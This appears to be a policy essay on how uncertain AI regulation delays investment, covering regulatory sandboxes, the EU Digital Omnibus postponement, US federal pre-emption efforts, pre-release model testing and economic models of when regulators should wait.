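A safe harbour reduces uncertainty about enforcement by limiting the worst outcome, which delays investment most according to Bernanke's principle. But firms must be able to tell whether they meet its conditions. Even after US regulators offered lenders protection for "qualified" mortgages, lenders cut lending to borrowers near the likely limit until the regulators set it.

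When a rule has a review date, firms can expect it to stand until then. Stokey's model predicts that firms will pause investment as the date approaches, so overly frequent reviews could keep them waiting most of the time. Under the AI Act, the Commission considers every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, but its first full report on the Act is due only in August 2029. A review every four years should hardly affect a model that is out of date within a year. It matters more to a founder, but only if legislators leave the law alone between reviews, and they amended the AI Act three years before the first full report is due.

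### The British financial sandbox

Of these instruments, sandboxes have the best evidence, though it comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The regulator selects a group of firms, lets them test new products on a small scale and advises them on rules not written for such products.

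*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses the staggered introduction of the sandbox to estimate its effect on financial technology firms. An industry boom should lift both firms that have entered and similar firms that haven't yet, so it can't explain a gap that opens between them after entry. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%, for example from 10% to 15%. Entry also improved survival and patenting.

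The regulator may have picked firms that were already more attractive to investors, since a new product that looks useful and ready to test appeals to both. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, because both groups eventually passed the same selection. But a firm applies when it is ready to try its product on customers, which is also roughly when it would look for more money, so some of the 15% could be money that was coming anyway. A comparison with firms that only just missed selection would be more convincing, provided they were equally ready to launch.

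Even if the sandbox did cause the increase, investors may have responded because they learned that the product was legal or because they took admission as a sign of a good firm. Only the first is a benefit of settling the rules. Admission would also be a weaker sign of quality if the regulator admitted every firm, so a much larger sandbox might do less for each one.

If investors only moved money from rejected firms to admitted ones, the gap between them would widen without any gain for the industry. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts against this, as it found evidence that the same sandbox had benefits beyond its participants. Ahern is more reserved, noting that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms inside, and that policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on whether they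 increase competition.

### What Europe's AI sandboxes have delivered

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another state's. These offer less than some financial sandboxes. Ahern points out that they can't relax the rules, and that taking part gives a firm no presumption that its product complies. Participants do get advice, and the Act protects them from its administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. A firm that worries about confidentiality, or can follow a standard instead, may not think joining is worth the effort. The sandboxes should therefore be most useful before the standards exist, but almost none have been open during that period.

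*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, repeats a count from August 2025 in which Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building theirs, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced nothing. The Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes were still a draft, so governments had to design their sandboxes on their own. By May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the sandbox deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, Spain's was still the only working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Germany had run a simulation with its data protection authority, which ended with a report in March 2026.

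Spain's AI sandbox received 44 applications and accepted 12 high-risk systems, 11 of which had finished when it closed in June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) describes three phases: training and advice on the law, adapting the systems, and checking that they complied. The ministry presents the project as a success but gives no figures on sales, funding or time saved. If each of the 27 EU member states took 11 systems a year through a sandbox, fewer than 300 would benefit annually.

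Most firms will get more from the sandbox's 16 guides than from the sandbox itself. According to the OECD, these include introductions to the law's concepts, technical guides to particular requirements and a self-assessment checklist. Any company can use them, including one that never applied to the sandbox. However, they aren't binding, and the Commission's guidelines could still contradict them.

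Regulators running national sandboxes may also answer the same question differently. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms look for the country with the most convenient interpretation. This would settle the rules for each participant but make them less settled across Europe.

The new deadline also leaves too little time. Sandboxes must be open by 2 August 2027, and the duties for a screening tool start four months later. Spain's first sandbox round took at least ten months, so a firm that entered a similar programme on 2 August would still be in it when the law began to apply to its product.

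### The Digital Omnibus as a test of postponement

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The case for the delay is that the standards and many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready in time. According to the preamble, keeping the old date would have risked a significant increase in costs. A company that had to comply without standards would have paid lawyers to guess what the rules required, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

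The final version also set the start date more firmly than the Commission's proposal would have. Under the proposal, the rules would have started once standards or other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for a screening tool. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that both Parliament and the member states rejected this floating date. Firms lost nothing, because the latest possible date stayed the same and an earlier one was ruled out. However, the public gave up the earlier protection it would have had if the standards had come quickly.

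Another law firm, White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, welcomed the added certainty but observed that the amendment doesn't materially reduce the work of complying. Some of that work is still undefined. For example, guidance on how makers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The preamble says that the Commission "should" have supporting measures ready in good time, but nothing delays the duties if it doesn't.

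The case against the Omnibus is that it taught firms to doubt deadlines. Suppose preparing for a deadline costs a company 2, and being unprepared when the duties start costs it 5 in lost sales. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that the date will hold is above 40%. In early 2025 most firms would probably have put it well above that. After one postponement, a company that puts the chance at 35% does better not to prepare. If enough companies reason this way, few will be ready in December 2027, and legislators will hear the same complaints that persuaded them last time. Empion, the recruitment-software firm that had started its risk analysis early, gained less from the delay than a competitor that had done nothing.

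Firms also had very little notice. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". Companies could not have worked out the final date from the negotiations either. For systems already on sale, the Commission and the member states wanted to delay the duty to mark AI-generated content until February 2027, while Parliament wanted November 2026. According to Cuatrecasas, the final date of 2 December 2026 matched none of these positions.

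How much a postponement damages credibility should depend on its cause. Moving a date because companies complained gives them reason to complain again, whereas a delay caused by unfinished standards is no longer needed once they are ready. The Omnibus had elements of both, since its preamble mentions late standards and consultations with "stakeholders". A sensible firm would therefore watch the standards bodies more closely than the official date. If the standards come out by the middle of 2027, the new date is likely to hold.

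The Omnibus also made grandfathering more generous, or at least clearer. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties. The start-up could sell its screening tool to a single customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2028, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. That gives it a strong reason to launch before December 2027, and the postponement gives it sixteen more months to do so. The amendment therefore reduces waiting by encouraging firms to launch before the duties start.

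The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified paperwork for somewhat larger firms and took most of the Act's direct duties off machinery makers. If European AI investment rises in 2027, it will be hard to tell from investment data whether the settled date or the looser rules caused the increase.

### One American standard, so far only promised

In the United States, the main problem is how many governments could make AI rules. If understanding and documenting compliance with one state's AI law costs $30,000, a start-up that sells its screening tool in ten states would pay $300,000 before its first sale. A company a hundred times larger would pay the same. One national law could remove most of that cost, even if it were as strict as the average state law.

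The executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 promised a single national standard for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, it told the administration to work with Congress on a standard that would override conflicting state laws while protecting children, copyright and local communities. In the meantime, a new task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws could lose federal broadband money.

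But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and Congress still hadn't passed a national standard a year later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. A company selling in Colorado at the beginning of 2026 therefore had more to consider than before the order. The state's law might start in June as planned, a court might block it, Congress might override it or the state might rewrite it to avoid a fight. (The state did rewrite it, though one can't tell how much the order contributed.)

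Defenders of the order can reply that it was never meant to settle anything by itself. Without pressure, Congress might leave the question to the states for a decade, and one clear rule would be worth a year or two of lawsuits. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also favour stable national laws, but they object to this way of pursuing them. The defenders' argument depends on Congress acting, because if the bill fails, firms will have paid for the disputes and still have to follow each state's law.

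How long a national law lasts also matters. The House draft from June would suspend state laws for only three years. That covers the whole commercial life of a model, so it would settle expectations for a developer deciding what to release next. A start-up's investors usually look further ahead, and they would have to guess what happens when the suspension ends. Wind developers faced a similar problem each time their tax credit neared expiry.

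### Testing before release

For the most advanced models, the administration chose voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licence. Yet that month officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes this as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

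Early testing could settle much of the uncertainty, because a developer would hear the government's objections while it could still change the model or keep it private. This is especially valuable before the developer publishes weights. Thirty days is about 8% of the life of a model that lasts a year, a delay most developers could bear. An informal arrangement also lets officials change their tests as models change, and publishing the tests in detail might help developers train models to pass them.

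The secrecy undoes much of this for anyone outside the arrangement. A company that has already handed over a model has some idea of what officials look for and how long they take. A start-up planning its first large model doesn't know whether the framework will cover it, what a bad result would mean or whether it can safely refuse. The government could publish who is covered, how long testing takes and what happens afterwards without revealing the test questions.

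### An antitrust safe harbour in return for open models

The leading AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, so that they can work together on security. The legal uncertainty is real enough that a bill has been written to address it. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation, and an article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can discourage cautious companies. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

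In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed that any laboratory using the antitrust safe harbour should have to publish the weights of capable models at regular, announced intervals, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that American companies publish weights voluntarily and irregularly, so developers, unable to plan around the next release, turn to Chinese models. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies compete to offer the same American model, pushing its price towards the cost of computing.

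Laboratories would then know which forms of cooperation are legal, and start-ups would know roughly when they could get a better open model. A laboratory should accept if legal cover for cooperation is worth more to it than the subscriptions it would lose by publishing an older model. Otherwise it will go on cooperating cautiously, or not at all.

The safe harbour covers cooperation between competitors, so it wouldn't by itself protect a developer from liability for what people do with its weights. A laboratory that fears such liability would be promising to release weights on a schedule, which is irreversible, and giving up its chance to wait for the law to become clear. It wouldn't have to release a model that failed the risk evaluation, but this exception brings back some of the uncertainty for everyone else, because a start-up waiting for the next release would have to guess whether the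 model will pass. The critics' objection also still applies, since a company could get the antitrust protection first and then publish models too weak to matter. The trade would therefore need a clear definition of "capable".

### When the regulator should wait

Governments face their own version of the start-up's decision, because a rule can be hard to undo once it has closed companies or shaped products. Suppose there is an even chance that screening tools discriminate badly. If they do, a strict rule adopted now prevents harm worth 10. If they don't, it destroys products worth 6. Acting now is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the government waits a year for evidence, it adopts the rule only if the tools prove harmful, but harm worth 3 happens in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth half of 7, or 3.5. (All figures are in today's money.)

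The government gains 1.5 by waiting, but it should act now if firms and their customers lose more than 1.5 because the question stays open for a year. It should also act now if waiting would let through more than 6 of the 10 in harm. That much harm is more likely to get through with published weights than with a hosted screening tool.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have switched can't go back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

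Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the harm in each is between one and five times its output. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries go first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the possible damage grows with its abilities, while a short delay forgoes little compared with the benefits still to come.

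Those decades depend on guesses, including the 20%, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The more robust result is that private firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Some of the delayed investment that earlier studies count as a loss may therefore be a gain, if the projects were dangerous and this became clear over time.

Acemoglu and Lensman's "regulatory sandbox" works very differently from Spain's programme of the same name. Industries with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely, and the government bars the others from using it until a set date. Regulators can gain time to learn, while every industry knows from the first day when it may use the technology.

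The result also assumes that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach people more, and leave the question to later work. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. They defend leaving requirements open because people learn by applying them in practice, and they warn that settling the details too early would cut that learning short. If they are right, an unsettled rule is useful only as long as firms go ahead anyway, because a rule vague enough to stop them from building would also stop the learning.

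Deckenbrunnen and colleagues distinguish between the law, the standards that interpret it and the tests that engineers run. Uncertainty has different effects at each level. A firm can build a screening tool while experts debate how best to measure its accuracy, and the debate may improve the measure. The firm can learn much less from not knowing whether the law will start in 2026 or 2027. A government that wants to keep learning could therefore leave some tests unsettled while fixing the dates, the firms covered and the maximum penalty.

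Unsettled rules are a crude way to slow dangerous projects, because firms respond to their own potential losses. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Such a company has little reason to wait for a rule, while the maker of a harmless hospital tool may wait for years because hospitals' lawyers are cautious.
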